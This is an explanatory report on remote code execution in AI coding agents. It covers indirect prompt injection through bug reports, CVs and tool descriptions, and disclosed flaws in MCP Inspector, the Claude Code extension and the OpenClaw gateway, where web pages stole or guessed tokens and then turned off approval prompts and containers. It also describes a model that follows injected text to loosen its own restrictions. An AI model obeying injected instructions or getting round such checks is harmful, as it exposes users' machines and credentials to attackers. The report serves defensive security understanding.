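# Arbitrary Code Execution in Tool-Using AI Agents: Prompt Injection and Unvalidated Network Interfaces

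## How an AI agent comes to run commands, and the two routes by which attackers reach them

An AI agent is a language model running in a software loop that lets it call tools and act on the results. Tools are functions that do things such as read a file, fetch a web page or run a shell command. The model itself produces only text, and the agent turns some of that text into actions on a real machine. Programmers now use agents to edit code, run tests and install packages.

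Arbitrary code execution means that an attacker can run commands of their choice on a machine. It is called "remote" if they do so from another machine. In ordinary software, the attacker usually has to find a bug that turns data into running code. An agent with a shell tool turns text into running code by design, so the attacker only has to get text to the agent.

An attacker can get an agent to run a harmful command by two routes. On the network route, the attacker connects to the software that carries commands to the agent. On the content route, the attacker writes something the agent will later read, such as a bug report or a web page, and the model itself requests the harmful command. Researchers and vendors disclosed flaws of both kinds in 2025 and 2026.

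### The agent loop

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a program that crashes whenever someone enters a date without a year. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) explains how Codex CLI, OpenAI's command-line coding agent, handles this kind of request. Other coding agents work in much the same way.

1. The agent's software assembles a prompt. It contains standing instructions, a list of the available tools, the name of the current folder and the developer's request.
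2. The software sends the prompt to the model. The model returns either a final answer or a tool call, which is a piece of structured text that names a tool and supplies its inputs. Here it names the shell tool and supplies a command that searches the project for date-handling code.
3. The software runs that command on the developer's machine. The model executes nothing itself.
4. The software adds the command's output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back to the model.
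5. The model requests another call, perhaps to open a file, change a line or run the tests. The cycle repeats until the model returns a message for the developer in place of a tool call.

One request can lead to hundreds of tool calls, so the developer will rarely follow them all. Any protection has to come between the model's tool call and the moment the software carries it out. The software can show an approval prompt, which asks the user to confirm the action. It can also run the command in a sandbox, where the operating system or a virtual machine limits the files, networks and processes the command can reach. Without either protection, the command runs with all the developer's permissions.

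Codex also keeps each earlier prompt intact at the start of the next one, and it carries tool output over when the developer sends a new message. Unless the software has compressed the conversation, a hostile sentence from the first file is still in the context when the model produces its fiftieth tool call, so it can take effect later.

### Tools from outside: the Model Context Protocol

Many of an agent's tools come from other programs. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open standard that Anthropic introduced in November 2024, gives agents a common way to connect to these programs. Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) defines three roles. The host is the application that contains the agent. A server is a program that offers tools, either on the same machine or across the internet. The host creates a separate client to handle its connection to each server. The host keeps the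 full conversation and is responsible for enforcing consent and security policy.

In the date-bug example, one MCP server might fetch the bug report from an issue tracker while another queries a test database. The host often starts a local server as an ordinary program and exchanges messages with it through standard input and output. A settings file that lists local MCP servers therefore contains commands for the host to run, and anyone who can change the file can choose those commands.

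The model picks a tool by reading a description that the server supplies. Shen, Toyoda and Leung (2026) point out in *MCP-38*, a catalog of threats to MCP systems, that this description is free text and that the protocol does not validate it. A server's author can therefore get text to the model before any tool has run.

The standard leaves much to its implementers. The US National Security Agency's guidance paper *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) observed in May that authorization was optional and that many implementations had no authentication. In July the project behind the standard, Model Context Protocol (2026), released a revision that removed protocol-level sessions and tightened the authorization rules. None of the announced changes separates instructions from data in tool output.

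### The network route

An agent that runs in a terminal can take its user's commands from the keyboard. Other agents, such as the open-source personal agent OpenClaw, have a gateway, a server process that accepts connections from clients and passes their commands to the agent. This lets the user control the same agent from an editor, a browser tab or a phone. If the gateway accepts commands from anyone who connects, an attacker who can reach it can control the agent too.

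If the interface accepts tool calls directly, the attacker can bypass the model. If it accepts only chat messages, the attacker's message arrives labeled as the user's own request, so the attacker doesn't need to disguise it.

Developers have often relied on the loopback address to keep strangers from reaching their servers. Programs on the same machine use this address (usually 127.0.0.1, also called localhost) to reach each other, and other machines cannot connect to a server that listens only there. If the server is set to 0.0.0.0 instead, it accepts connections on every network interface, which can expose it to the whole office or the whole internet.

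Loopback blocks direct connections from other machines, but the developer's web browser runs scripts written by strangers. When a script on a web page connects to the loopback address, 127.0.0.1, the connection starts on the developer's machine, just as one from the developer's editor would.

Browsers restrict such scripts through the same-origin policy. W3C's *Same Origin Policy* defines an origin as the combination of a page's scheme, host and port. The http and https versions of a site therefore have different origins, and so do two servers on different ports of 127.0.0.1. A script from one origin generally cannot read documents from another. PortSwigger's *Same-origin policy (SOP)* explains that a browser can attach a user's login cookies to a request that a different site triggered, so without the policy any malicious page the user visited could read their email.

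However, the policy mainly restricts reading. For many simple requests, the browser sends the request and the server processes it before the browser withholds the reply from the script. This stops the script from reading an inbox, but it does little to protect a server that runs a command as soon as a request arrives, because the command has already run when the reply is withheld.

The same-origin policy does not apply to WebSockets, which are lasting two-way connections between a client and a server. A page can open a WebSocket to a server at another origin and, if the server accepts, both send messages and read the replies. The browser's opening request includes an Origin header, which identifies where the request came from, but the server is responsible for acting on it.

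A local gateway that ignores the header and requires no session token (a long random secret that a client must present first) will therefore treat a hostile web page like any other client. The developer only has to visit the page for it to reach the gateway. Some browsers now ask for permission before a public website can contact the local machine, so whether the attack works depends partly on the browser and its version.

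To address this, Model Context Protocol (2026) requires servers that use HTTP to check the Origin header on every incoming connection and reject connections whose Origin is invalid. It also recommends that local servers accept connections only at 127.0.0.1. The specification protects users only if developers implement it, and it does not apply to gateways that use other protocols.

### The content route

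To fix the date bug, the developer's agent may read the bug report, comments in the source code, a software library's documentation and a web page about the error message. *Prompt Injection Attacks on Agentic Coding Assistants* (Maloyan and Namiot, 2026) lists these among the places where an attacker can leave instructions, along with package manifests and the rules files that tell a coding agent how to behave in a project. Some of these places are open to almost anyone. For example, a stranger with a free account can file a bug report on a typical public repository.

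If the report contains text that the model treats as an instruction, the model may request a tool call that the attacker wanted, and the agent's software will carry it out like any other. This is prompt injection, in which a model treats an attacker's text as instructions. It is indirect here because the text arrives in content the agent reads. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. Without access to the recruiter's system, a candidate can hide a sentence in their CV that directs the model to approve it.

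On this route the attacker depends on the model, which may ignore the planted text. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian (2026), in *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation*, tested five attack scenarios on seven models and found that susceptibility varied substantially between models.

The software can't simply mark the bug report as data, although databases solved a similar problem by separating data from commands. Suppose a website looks up customers by surname. A careless program pastes whatever the visitor typed into a command in SQL, the language of database queries, so a visitor who types SQL instead of a surname can change what the command does. A parameterized query prevents this. The program gives the database a fixed command with an empty slot and supplies the surname separately. The database has already determined which part is the command, so it treats anything in the slot as data.

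A language model has no separate slot for data, as a parameterized query does. It receives its instructions, the developer's request and the contents of the bug report as one sequence of tokens (the small units into which software divides text) and predicts what comes next. Developers can label the parts. Codex, for instance, assigns its messages roles that rank from system through developer and user to assistant, and training can make a model give more weight to the higher ranks. But a trained model only tends to follow the ranking, whereas a parameterized query keeps data separate from commands whatever the input.

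Judging from current language models, David C concludes that prompt injection may never be completely fixable in the way SQL injection is, though this is not proven. He suggests treating the model as a "confused deputy", the standard term for a privileged component that someone with fewer privileges can induce to act for them. Programmers can normally fix a confused deputy, but he regards language models as inherently confusable. Designers should therefore assume that an injection will sometimes succeed, and ask what an attacker could do with direct access to every tool the agent has.

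Whether a program can contain an injected instruction depends on the tools it gives the model. Tsigkopoulos and Ntantogian argue that the model usually passes the attacker's influence to components that trust its output too much, rather than creating a new flaw in the systems behind it. Some of those components can be protected. If the model's only job is to supply a surname, the program can still put that surname in a parameterized query, and the worst outcome is a search for the wrong customer. A general shell tool has no equivalent protection, because its input is the command itself. Once the model has accepted the attacker's instruction, the remaining defenses are to limit which commands may run, require someone to approve them, and limit what they can reach.

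### Where the code runs

The harm from arbitrary code execution depends greatly on where the command runs. A command that runs directly on the developer's machine normally has the developer's permissions. It can read source code, install other programs, copy saved passwords and access keys, and use those keys to get into company systems. Inside a sandbox, the same command can reach only what the sandbox allows, which in a well-configured one might be only a copy of the project. To reach anything else, the attacker needs another flaw that lets code out of the sandbox.

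If a sandbox holds an access key and has an open internet connection, an attacker can steal the key without leaving the sandbox. A sandbox also may not cover every tool. According to Bolin, the Codex sandbox applies only to the shell tool that Codex provides, and tools from MCP servers have to enforce their own limits. A developer could therefore truthfully call such an agent sandboxed even though one of its tools runs with full access to the machine.

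### CVE numbers and CVSS scores

Public reports of these flaws usually carry a number from Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE), an international catalog of security flaws. An organization authorized by the CVE program, often the vendor of the affected product, assigns the number, which consists of a year and a serial number. For example, CVE-2025-6514 identifies a flaw in mcp-remote, a package that connects MCP clients to remote servers. Shen and colleagues describe how a malicious server could exploit the flaw to run commands on the client's machine by supplying a crafted address during login.

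The number lets everyone refer to the same flaw. It does not indicate how serious the flaw is, whether anyone has exploited it, or whether a fix exists. The lack of a number does not show that a product is safe either, because a company that fixes a flaw in its own online service may never request one.

The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10. Scores from 7.0 to 8.9 count as high, and scores of 9.0 and above as critical. Advisories normally quote the base score, which assessors calculate from the properties of the flaw: whether an attacker can exploit it over a network, how difficult that is, what privileges the attacker needs beforehand, whether a user has to do something such as open a page, and how much the attack would harm the system's confidentiality, integrity and availability.

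The CVSS base score doesn't measure the probability of attack, because it leaves out how many people run the software and whether criminals are already exploiting the flaw. Two assessors can also score the same flaw differently. The score fits the content route poorly because CVSS has no separate entry for the chance that a model will follow injected text. Assessors have to include that uncertainty in the general entry for difficulty or leave it out. An open gateway and a prompt injection may therefore both score 9 and cause similar damage, but differ greatly in how likely a given attempt is to succeed.

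## MCP Inspector and the Claude Code editor extension: local servers without authentication

In early 2025, two of Anthropic's developer tools ran local servers that a web page could reach through the visitor's browser, and neither server checked who was connecting. A flaw in MCP Inspector, a program for testing MCP servers, let a page run commands on the developer's machine (CVE-2025-49596, CVSS 9.4). A flaw in the Claude Code extension, which connects Anthropic's coding agent to a code editor, let a page read the developer's files (CVE-2025-52882, CVSS 8.8). Anthropic released fixes for both on 13 June 2025.

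### MCP Inspector: a proxy that starts programs

MCP Inspector lets developers try out an MCP server's tools without setting up a whole agent. Tenable, the security company that first reported the flaw, counted more than 38,000 downloads a week. Some developers may have run the Inspector without choosing to. In *Critical RCE Vulnerability in Anthropic MCP Inspector*, an account of the flaw for Oligo Security, Lumelsky (2025) notes that the quickstart guide for Anthropic's Python kit recommends a command that also starts the Inspector.

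The Inspector consists of a web interface and a proxy. Developers use the web interface in their browser to connect to an MCP server and try it out. For many local MCP servers, the client has to start the server, but a web page can't start programs on the computer. The proxy can, because it is an ordinary process that runs outside the browser. The web interface sends it the command that starts the developer's server, and the proxy runs the command and passes messages between the server and the page.

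The proxy started programs by design. Developers write MCP servers in many languages and start them in many ways, so it is hard to limit the proxy to a short list of safe commands. But the proxy had no way to check whether a command came from the Inspector's own page. OSV's *CVE-2025-49596* (2025), the flaw's entry in a public vulnerability database, attributes it to missing authentication between the web interface and the proxy.

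Tenable's researchers found the problem by watching the traffic between the page and the proxy. The page's request contained a command but no password or token. They replaced the command with one that only waited ten seconds, and the proxy ran it.

### Listening on every network interface

An attacker on the same network didn't need a browser. The proxy's code specified a port but no address, so it accepted connections on every network interface. Anyone on the same network could send the proxy a command, which would run with the permissions of whoever had started the Inspector. If a developer had started the Inspector on a public server, anyone on the internet could do the same.

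Recorded Future's *Anthropic MCP Inspector* reports 560 Inspector instances on Shodan, a search engine for devices connected to the internet. Most were in the United States and China. Recorded Future did not know which versions they ran, so some may already have had the fix. The count also leaves out Inspectors behind a home router or company firewall. Shodan can't reach those, but a web page still could through the developer's browser.

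Other MCP servers have had the same flaw. Datadog Security Labs' *CVE-2025-52882* (2025) mentions it under the name NeighborJack and explains that a server set to listen at 0.0.0.0 is open to attack from the local network. The severity depends on the server's tools. An attacker on that network gains very little from a server that only looks up the weather, but could run any command through the Inspector's proxy.

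### Cross-site request forgery, 0.0.0.0 and DNS rebinding

A firewall can block other machines on the network, but it does not stop the developer's own browser from connecting to a server on the same machine. Researchers described three techniques that a malicious web page could use to exploit this.

The simplest attack was cross-site request forgery (CSRF), in which a page from one site makes the visitor's browser send a request to a different server, and that server acts on it as though the user had intended it. The attacker usually relies on the login cookies that the browser attaches. The Inspector had no login, so the page only had to send its proxy a request that contained a command.

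The same-origin policy would normally have prevented the page from reading the reply, although the command would already have run. Servers can relax this policy through cross-origin resource sharing (CORS), which lets them specify which other origins may read their replies, and the Inspector's proxy allowed all of them. Before some cross-origin requests, browsers also check whether the server will accept the request, and the proxy's settings approved these checks too. Tenable concluded that an attacker could take over a developer's machine just by getting the developer to visit a malicious website.

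The second technique connected to the address 0.0.0.0. This address should have no use as a destination, but macOS and Linux treat a connection to it as a connection to the same machine. Windows blocks such connections (Help Net Security, *“0.0.0.0-Day” vulnerability affects Chrome, Safari and Firefox*, 2024).

This mattered because Chrome had begun to restrict requests from public websites to private addresses. In a 2024 proposal, developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, acknowledged that the restriction covered the usual loopback addresses but had overlooked 0.0.0.0. A page blocked from reaching 127.0.0.1 could therefore reach the same server at 0.0.0.0. The developers said the few sites that used the address seemed to be "almost entirely malware". *0.0.0.0 Day* (Lumelsky, 2024) brought the problem to wider attention that August, and Help Net Security reported that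 attackers had already exploited it.

The 0.0.0.0 trick was probably not essential to the attack on the Inspector. According to Chrome for Developers' *Private Network Access on hold* (2024), Chrome's restriction then applied only to pages not loaded over a secure connection. Google had planned to require local servers to opt in before any public page could reach them, but paused this plan because of compatibility problems. An attacker with an HTTPS page could therefore still try 127.0.0.1, the address Tenable used in its example. Using 0.0.0.0 mainly helped attackers whose pages Chrome would otherwise have blocked.

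The third technique, DNS rebinding, makes the local server appear to have the same origin as the attacker's page. It works because browsers compare origins by the name of the host, while the domain name system (DNS) decides which numerical address that name leads to. Whoever owns a domain can change the address at any time. The attack on the Inspector would have had three steps:

1. The developer opens a page on the attacker's domain, and the page's script connects to a server that the attacker runs under that name.
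2. The attacker changes the DNS record so that the same name leads to the developer's own machine.
3. The script connects again. The name has not changed, so the browser treats the local proxy as part of the attacker's site and lets the script read its replies.

Tenable cautions that success depends on the victim's browser and operating system. Rebinding added little against the vulnerable Inspector, which already let every origin read its replies. But Anthropic could not have fixed the flaw by tightening the CORS setting alone, because an attacker could have used rebinding to make the browser treat requests to the Inspector as same-origin.

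A server can detect DNS rebinding by checking the Host header, which contains the hostname the browser requested. After rebinding, the header still contains the attacker's domain, so a server that accepts only "localhost" or 127.0.0.1 will reject the request.

### Disclosure and the fix in version 0.14.1

The timeline in Tenable's *Anthropic MCP Inspector Remote Code Execution* begins on 6 March 2025, when Tenable asked Anthropic for a security contact. The two companies then spent almost three weeks discussing whose disclosure policy would apply. Tenable sent the details on 26 March, and Anthropic acknowledged them the same day. On 18 April Oligo also reported the flaw, with a demonstration that started from a public website. Anthropic replied that it already had a report and was working on a fix.

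Anthropic confirmed the fix on 13 June, 79 days after receiving the details. Tenable had alerted Anthropic to public material about the flaw a week earlier. Attackers could therefore read about the flaw for at least a week before users had a patched version.

As of version 0.14.1, the Inspector generates a random session token when it starts, displays it in the developer's terminal and includes it in the link that opens the web interface. The proxy rejects requests without the token. It also listens only on the loopback address and accepts only the Inspector's own local page as an origin. Lumelsky adds that it checks the Host header.

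The token alone would stop all the attacks described above, since neither a neighbor nor a malicious page has it. The other checks matter if the token leaks or the developer turns it off, which the Inspector allows through a setting whose name begins with "DANGEROUSLY". In that case, the loopback address still keeps out neighbors, the Origin check stops ordinary cross-site requests, and the Host check stops rebinding.

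Some projects include their own copy of the Inspector, so Lumelsky advised developers to update each of these copies, as well as the global installation, to get the fix.

### Whether browsers have closed the 0.0.0.0 gap

Current desktop browsers appear to have largely closed it, though at different times. Safari's engine, WebKit, was early. *Block connections to 0.0.0.0* (Finkel, 2024) proposed a change in June 2024, and the project adopted it the next day.

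Mozilla employee smayya announced in *Firefox Blocks 0.0.0.0 IP Addresses* that Nightly 131, a test version of Firefox, blocked the address and that the block would later reach release users. This inconvenienced some developers, because local servers often print a link to 0.0.0.0 when they start. In response to valentin's request in *URIFixup should replace 0.0.0.0 with 127.0.0.1*, Firefox 136 began to substitute 127.0.0.1 when a user opens such a link from the address bar.

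Chromium's developers planned to finish their own block by version 133, but Lumelsky still described both Chromium and Firefox as unpatched in June 2025. The claim about Firefox is hard to reconcile with Mozilla's bug record, unless the block had not yet reached all release users.

The difference between the two addresses has since become less important, because an attacker gains nothing by switching between them in a browser that follows WICG's *Local Network Access*. This draft specification puts 0.0.0.0 in the same category as 127.0.0.1 and requires a public page to get the user's permission to reach either. Chrome introduced this kind of prompt in version 142, according to Chromium's *Intent to Extend Experiment*. Mozilla's *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q2* (2026) describes a gradual rollout in desktop Firefox versions 151 to 153.

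Safari's engine, WebKit, blocks 0.0.0.0, but in July *Widen IPAddressSpace to distinguish loopback from other local addresses* (Gower, 2026) was still preparing the code for wider local network restrictions. Blocking 0.0.0.0 does not stop requests to 127.0.0.1, so a local server still needs its own checks.

### The Claude Code extension: a random port in place of a secret

Claude Code runs in a terminal and has no direct access to the developer's editor. The extension sends it information about which files are open, which lines the developer has selected and which errors the editor has found. Anthropic made versions for Visual Studio Code (VS Code), editors derived from it such as Cursor and Windsurf, and JetBrains editors.

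The extension acts as an MCP server, and Claude Code connects to it as a client. According to Datadog Security Labs, the two communicated over a WebSocket, a connection type that the MCP standard does not specify. Unlike the Inspector's proxy, the extension's server listened only on the loopback address, but it accepted any client on the same machine, including a script in the developer's browser.

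Because the same-origin policy does not apply to WebSockets, a malicious page could connect to the extension without using 0.0.0.0 or DNS rebinding, then list its tools, call them and read the results. Browsers did not warn the developer at the time. Chrome's permission prompt did not cover WebSockets until version 147, in April 2026, according to Visualware's *Chrome 147+ Local Network Access & WebSockets* (2026).

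The only obstacle was finding the right port. The MCP Inspector always used the same default port, but the extension's port varied, so a page had to search for it. There are only 65,536 port numbers, and a script can try many of them automatically until a successful connection identifies the server. Datadog's researchers found the extension this way in their demonstration.

A session token is much harder to guess. The one Tenable shows for the repaired Inspector has 64 hexadecimal digits, so no script could try a meaningful fraction of the 2<sup>256</sup> possible values.

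Anthropic added a token to the extension in version 1.0.24. Datadog's researchers compared the old and new packages and found that the extension now stores the token in a lock file on the developer's machine. Claude Code reads the token from the file and presents it when connecting. This works because Claude Code can read the developer's files and a web page ordinarily can't. A malicious page could previously use the extension to read files, but it would now need the token first.

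A malicious program running with the developer's permissions could presumably read the token from the lock file, but it could also read the developer's files without the extension.

Claude Code and its extensions update automatically, but the developer may have to restart the editor before the new version takes effect. By the time Datadog published its analysis in August 2025, Anthropic had also removed the vulnerable versions from the extension marketplaces.

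### What an attacker could do through the extension

Anthropic and Datadog describe the consequences differently. OSV's *GHSA-9f65-56v6-gxw7* (2025) reproduces Anthropic's advisory, which states that an attacker could read any file through the VS Code extension and see what the developer had open or selected. According to the advisory, the attacker could run code only in "limited situations", when the developer had a Jupyter notebook open and accepted a malicious prompt. A Jupyter notebook is a document that combines text with code the user can run from inside the editor.

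Datadog describes the flaw more broadly. It calls the flaw critical, although the 8.8 score it gives falls in the "high" range. It warns of possible remote command execution and lists running code in notebooks among the things an attacker could do. It says the user only has to visit a website for the attack to work, and does not mention the prompt.

Most of this difference comes from treating several outcomes as one attack. Visiting the page was enough to let the attacker connect and read files, as Datadog's researchers demonstrated with a file they had prepared themselves. The demonstration they describe did not include running code in a notebook without the user's approval, so it gives no reason to doubt the limit in Anthropic's advisory. Anthropic had an interest in making the flaw sound minor, but its account is more specific than Datadog's.

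The CVSS score does not settle the matter because it seems to combine the easier attack with some of the harm from the harder one. It lists user interaction as passive, the category for a victim who does something like visit a page, while accepting a prompt would normally count as active. But it also includes a serious effect on system integrity, which fits running code better than reading files.

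An attacker can do serious harm just by reading files. Datadog gives the example of a file that holds the developer's keys for Amazon's cloud service. With those keys, the attacker could get into the company's cloud systems without running a command on the developer's laptop.

The damage an attacker can do depends heavily on the functions behind the interface. The JetBrains version of the extension had the same flaw, and a malicious page could connect to it in the same way. But according to Anthropic's advisory, the attacker could only get lists of open files and syntax errors, and information about what the developer had selected. Through MCP Inspector, an attacker who made the same kind of connection could run any command immediately, without a notebook or an approval prompt.

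Authentication controls who can use these functions, but it does not make them less dangerous. After version 0.14.1, the Inspector's proxy could still start any program, and another flaw soon made it reachable again. GitLab's *Advisories for Npm/@Modelcontextprotocol/Inspector package* describes how an untrusted MCP server could return a crafted redirect address that put the attacker's script into the Inspector's web page. The script could then use the proxy to run commands. The Origin check could not be expected to stop it, because the script ran in the page that the proxy was meant to accept. Anthropic fixed the flaw in version 0.16.6 by validating the address and preventing such scripts from running.

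## OpenClaw's gateway: a stolen token and a guessed password

Early versions of MCP Inspector and the Claude Code extension accepted commands from any client that connected. The gateway of OpenClaw, the open-source personal agent, required a token or password, but in early 2026 researchers found two ways for a web page to take it over. In the first, a link made OpenClaw's control page send its stored token to the attacker (CVE-2026-25253, CVSS 8.8). In the second, called ClawJacked, a page guessed the user's password by making hundreds of attempts per second (CVE-2026-32025, CVSS 7.5). OpenClaw fixed the first flaw in version 2026.1.29 and the second in version 2026.2.25.

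### The gateway, its clients and its nodes

Peter Steinberger, an Austrian developer, created OpenClaw, which was previously called Clawdbot and Moltbot. It runs on the user's machine, connects to their messaging apps, calendar and files, and can run commands for them. *Your Browser Is a Backdoor to Your AI Agent* (Luz, 2026), an analysis for the company Oasis Security, reports that the project went from 9,000 to over 100,000 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub in five days.

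CyberInsider reported that the number of OpenClaw instances rose from about 1,000 to over 21,000 in the last week of January 2026. Neither this count nor the project's star count measures the number of users. People star projects they never install, and internet scans, the usual source of instance counts, can't detect a gateway that listens only on the loopback address. OpenClaw's gateway does this by default, though Ethiack's *One-click RCE on OpenClaw in under 2 hours* describes many instances on public servers with open ports.

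The gateway is a WebSocket server that stores the configuration, including access keys for model providers and messaging services. It also passes messages between the user, the model and any connected devices, which OpenClaw calls nodes. A node can be a phone, a Mac or another computer, and it offers functions such as taking a photo, reading contacts or running a system command.

Every program that controls OpenClaw connects to the gateway as a client. OpenClaw's *Gateway protocol* describes the opening exchange, in which the gateway sends a random challenge. The client replies with a client ID (the type of program, such as the command line or a phone app), the permissions it wants, and the token or password. It also signs the challenge with a key that identifies the device. The user normally has to approve a new device, a step called pairing.

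OpenClaw's *Operator scopes* explains that permissions are divided into scopes. A client with the read scope can view logs and conversations, while one with the write scope can send messages and call tools. Pairing and command approval have separate scopes. The administrator scope includes all the others and is the only one that allows configuration changes.

A client with administrator scope can do almost anything the owner can. According to Luz, it can instruct the agent, read past conversations, send messages as the user's bot, install extensions, schedule recurring jobs and pass commands to nodes. OpenClaw cautions that scopes are only a guardrail among clients trusted by one owner. They do not isolate hostile users from each other, so anyone who obtains the owner's credential has the owner's powers.

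### How a link gave away the token

Users can manage OpenClaw from a control page in their browser. The page kept the gateway's token in the browser's storage. A script from another site could not read it there, because the same-origin policy separates the storage of different origins. But an attacker could get the control page to send the token to them. In depthfirst's *1-Click RCE To Steal Your OpenClaw Data and Keys (CVE-2026-25253)* (2026), the security company that reported the flaw traces it to three steps:

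1. The control page accepted a gateway address from the link that opened it, and saved that address.
2. It connected to the address as soon as it loaded.
3. It included the stored token in its first message.

Each step is harmless by itself. A link that selects a gateway is convenient, and a real gateway needs the token. Together, the steps let an attacker obtain the token by getting a user to open a link that named the attacker's server as the gateway. OpenClaw's advisory, reproduced in OSV's *GHSA-g8p2-7wf7-98mq* (2026), identifies the root cause as the unvalidated address combined with the automatic connection.

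The attacker could now log in if the gateway was on the public internet, but most gateways were not. Listening on the loopback address did not prevent the token theft, because that setting restricts incoming connections and the user's browser sent the token to the attacker's server over an outgoing one.

The attacker still had to reach the gateway to use the token. depthfirst reached it through cross-site WebSocket hijacking, in which a page from one site opens a WebSocket to another server and acts as the user's own client. OpenClaw's gateway did not check the Origin header, so a page in the user's browser could connect to it at 127.0.0.1.

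In the usual form of this attack, the browser attaches the user's login cookies when it opens the connection, and the attacker needs nothing else. OpenClaw instead expected a token in the first message, so the malicious page needed the stolen token to log in. The attack also relied on the missing Origin check, which let the page use that token on a gateway that only the local machine could reach.

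In the full attack, the user visited a malicious page, which opened the control page through a crafted link. The control page sent its token to the attacker's server, and the malicious page used the token to log in to the local gateway. depthfirst reports that this took milliseconds and that the user did not have to type or approve anything. Ethiack independently found a one-click takeover using an automated testing tool, which took about an hour and 40 minutes without access to the source code.

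### Why approval prompts and the container gave no protection

OpenClaw had two protections against harmful commands. By default, it asked the user before the agent ran a dangerous command. Users could also have the agent run shell commands in a container, an isolated environment on the same machine.

depthfirst did not need to find a flaw in either of them, because the stolen token allowed the attacker to switch both off and then run commands on the host. The gateway managed the settings for these protections, and any client with administrator scope could change them. The command itself did not have to go through the model either, since the gateway can pass one directly to a node. A model that refused every harmful request would have made no difference.

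The protections were meant to limit what happens when the model makes a mistake or follows an injected instruction. They depend on settings that the owner controls, but an attacker with the owner's token could change those settings too.

Locking the settings would not have been enough, because the token also carried the scope for approving commands. An attacker who could not turn off the prompts could presumably have approved the commands instead. A protection can withstand a stolen token only if it depends on something the token does not provide. This could be a confirmation that the user can give only at the machine itself, or a limit outside OpenClaw's control, such as a virtual machine around the whole gateway.

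OpenClaw could also reduce the harm by giving the browser a weaker credential. According to its current documentation, a browser has only limited access after pairing and must request administrator access separately.

An attacker on the content route could try to change the same settings. The agent has a tool for editing the gateway's configuration, so a model that follows an injected instruction might use it to loosen its own restrictions. OpenClaw's developers kept a list of settings the model could not change. According to GitLab's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026), they maintained the list by hand and it fell behind as the configuration grew, which left the model able to change sensitive settings.

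A list of permitted settings is safer in this respect because a new setting stays locked until a developer adds it to the list. OSV's *GHSA-cwj3-vqpp-pmxr* (2026) lists 2026.4.23 as the first fixed version.

### What the confirmation dialog left open

According to The Hacker News (2026), OpenClaw released version 2026.1.29 on 30 January, two days before depthfirst published its account. The control page now asks the user to confirm a new gateway address before it connects. depthfirst advised users to replace any token that might have leaked, because an update does not cancel a token the attacker already has.

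The dialog prevents the attack from happening silently, but users can still approve an attacker's address. They have to judge an unfamiliar address, and the request may seem trustworthy because it appears on their real control page. A stronger fix would tie each token to its gateway, so that the control page would never send an existing token to a new address, even if the user approved it.

The release notes in *npm openclaw 2026.2.3* list a change to prevent leaks by requiring explicit credentials when someone overrides the gateway address. It is unclear from the entry whether the change covers the control page.

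A machine-written review by Zeroverse AI found two other weaknesses in version 2026.2.1. The control page still kept its token in browser storage, where any script running on the page could read it, and the gateway still did not check the Origin header.

Later advisories confirm that the stored token was a weakness. OSV's *GHSA-37gc-85xm-2ww6* describes a flaw that let someone who could change the assistant's identity settings, such as its name, run a script in the control page and steal the token. OpenClaw fixed this in version 2026.2.15 by removing the unsafe script and restricting which scripts the page may run. GitLab reports that the macOS app also put the gateway's token and password in the control page's web address, and lists version 2026.3.7 as the fix.

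The missing Origin check became part of the second attack.

### Guessing the password from a web page

Luz's attack worked against users who protected the gateway with a password they had chosen, instead of a random token, and who visited a malicious page. It did not require a stolen token or a crafted link. The attack combined three weaknesses.

By late February, the gateway checked the Origin header, but only for clients that identified themselves as the control page or the web chat. OpenClaw's developers had considered the check unnecessary for the command line and the phone apps, because those do not run in a browser. But each client reports its own type, so a script on a malicious page could send the command line's client ID, and the gateway would ignore the Origin header the browser had sent.

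The other two weaknesses came from how the gateway identified local clients. It checked only the connection's source address, which is 127.0.0.1 for a script in the user's browser. The gateway therefore classified the malicious page as local and relaxed two of its protections.

One was pairing. The gateway approved new local devices automatically without notifying the user, so a script that had the password could register itself as a trusted device. Automatic approval was a documented feature, and a copy of OpenClaw's documentation in Builderforce's *Gateway Protocol* describes it for loopback connections.

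The other was the limit on password attempts. The gateway normally allowed ten attempts in 60 seconds and locked clients out for five minutes if they exceeded this. It exempted loopback connections and did not record their failed attempts.

Most browsers allowed the connection, including Chrome, whose permission prompt did not yet cover WebSockets. Luz names Safari, which blocked such connections from secure pages, as the main exception.

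### How long the guessing takes

In Oasis's tests, a browser script made over 300 attempts per second, even though each one required a new connection and a new signature. The table compares that rate with the rate under the normal limit, where an attacker uses all ten attempts and then waits out the lockout.

| Passwords on the list | At 300 attempts per second | Ten attempts, then a five-minute lockout |
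|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 seconds | 45 minutes |
| 10,000 | 33 seconds | 3.5 days |
| 100,000 | 5 minutes 33 seconds | 34.7 days |

The last figure assumes that the attacker tries 100,000 passwords in 10,000 groups of ten, with five minutes between groups. An attacker could finish sooner by staying below the limit. Nine attempts a minute would never trigger the lockout, and the whole list would take just under eight days. The user would have to keep the malicious page open for that time, or keep returning to it.

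A limit on attempts therefore makes it impractical to try a large list of passwords, but an attacker could still guess one of the hundred most common in less than an hour.

Guessing a long random token is infeasible even without a limit on attempts. At 300 attempts per second, trying every possible 128-bit token would take about 3.6 × 10<sup>28</sup> years. OpenClaw could have prevented this attack by not letting users choose a password, although loopback connections would still have been exempt from the limit.

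### How serious the second flaw was

Oasis Security wrote in *OpenClaw Vulnerability* (2026) that any website could take over a developer's agent without user interaction. OpenClaw called the flaw "serious, but conditional" in its advisory, OSV's *GHSA-jmmg-jqc7-5qf4* (2026), because the gateway had to use a password and the attacker had to guess it. Both descriptions are accurate for a user with a weak password, but Oasis's is inaccurate for a user with a random token. The number of people at risk depended on how many had chosen a password, and Oasis gives no figure.

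Oasis demonstrated the attack with a script on an unrelated website. The script guessed the password, connected with full permissions and exchanged messages with the agent. In the demonstration Oasis describes, the script did not run a command on the machine, but depthfirst had already shown that a client with administrator scope could.

The severity ratings are also inconsistent. The advisory rates the flaw 7.5 under version 3 of CVSS but 5.7, or medium, under version 4. The version 3 rating differs from the first flaw's 8.8 in only one entry, the difficulty of the attack, which is higher here because the attacker has to guess a password.

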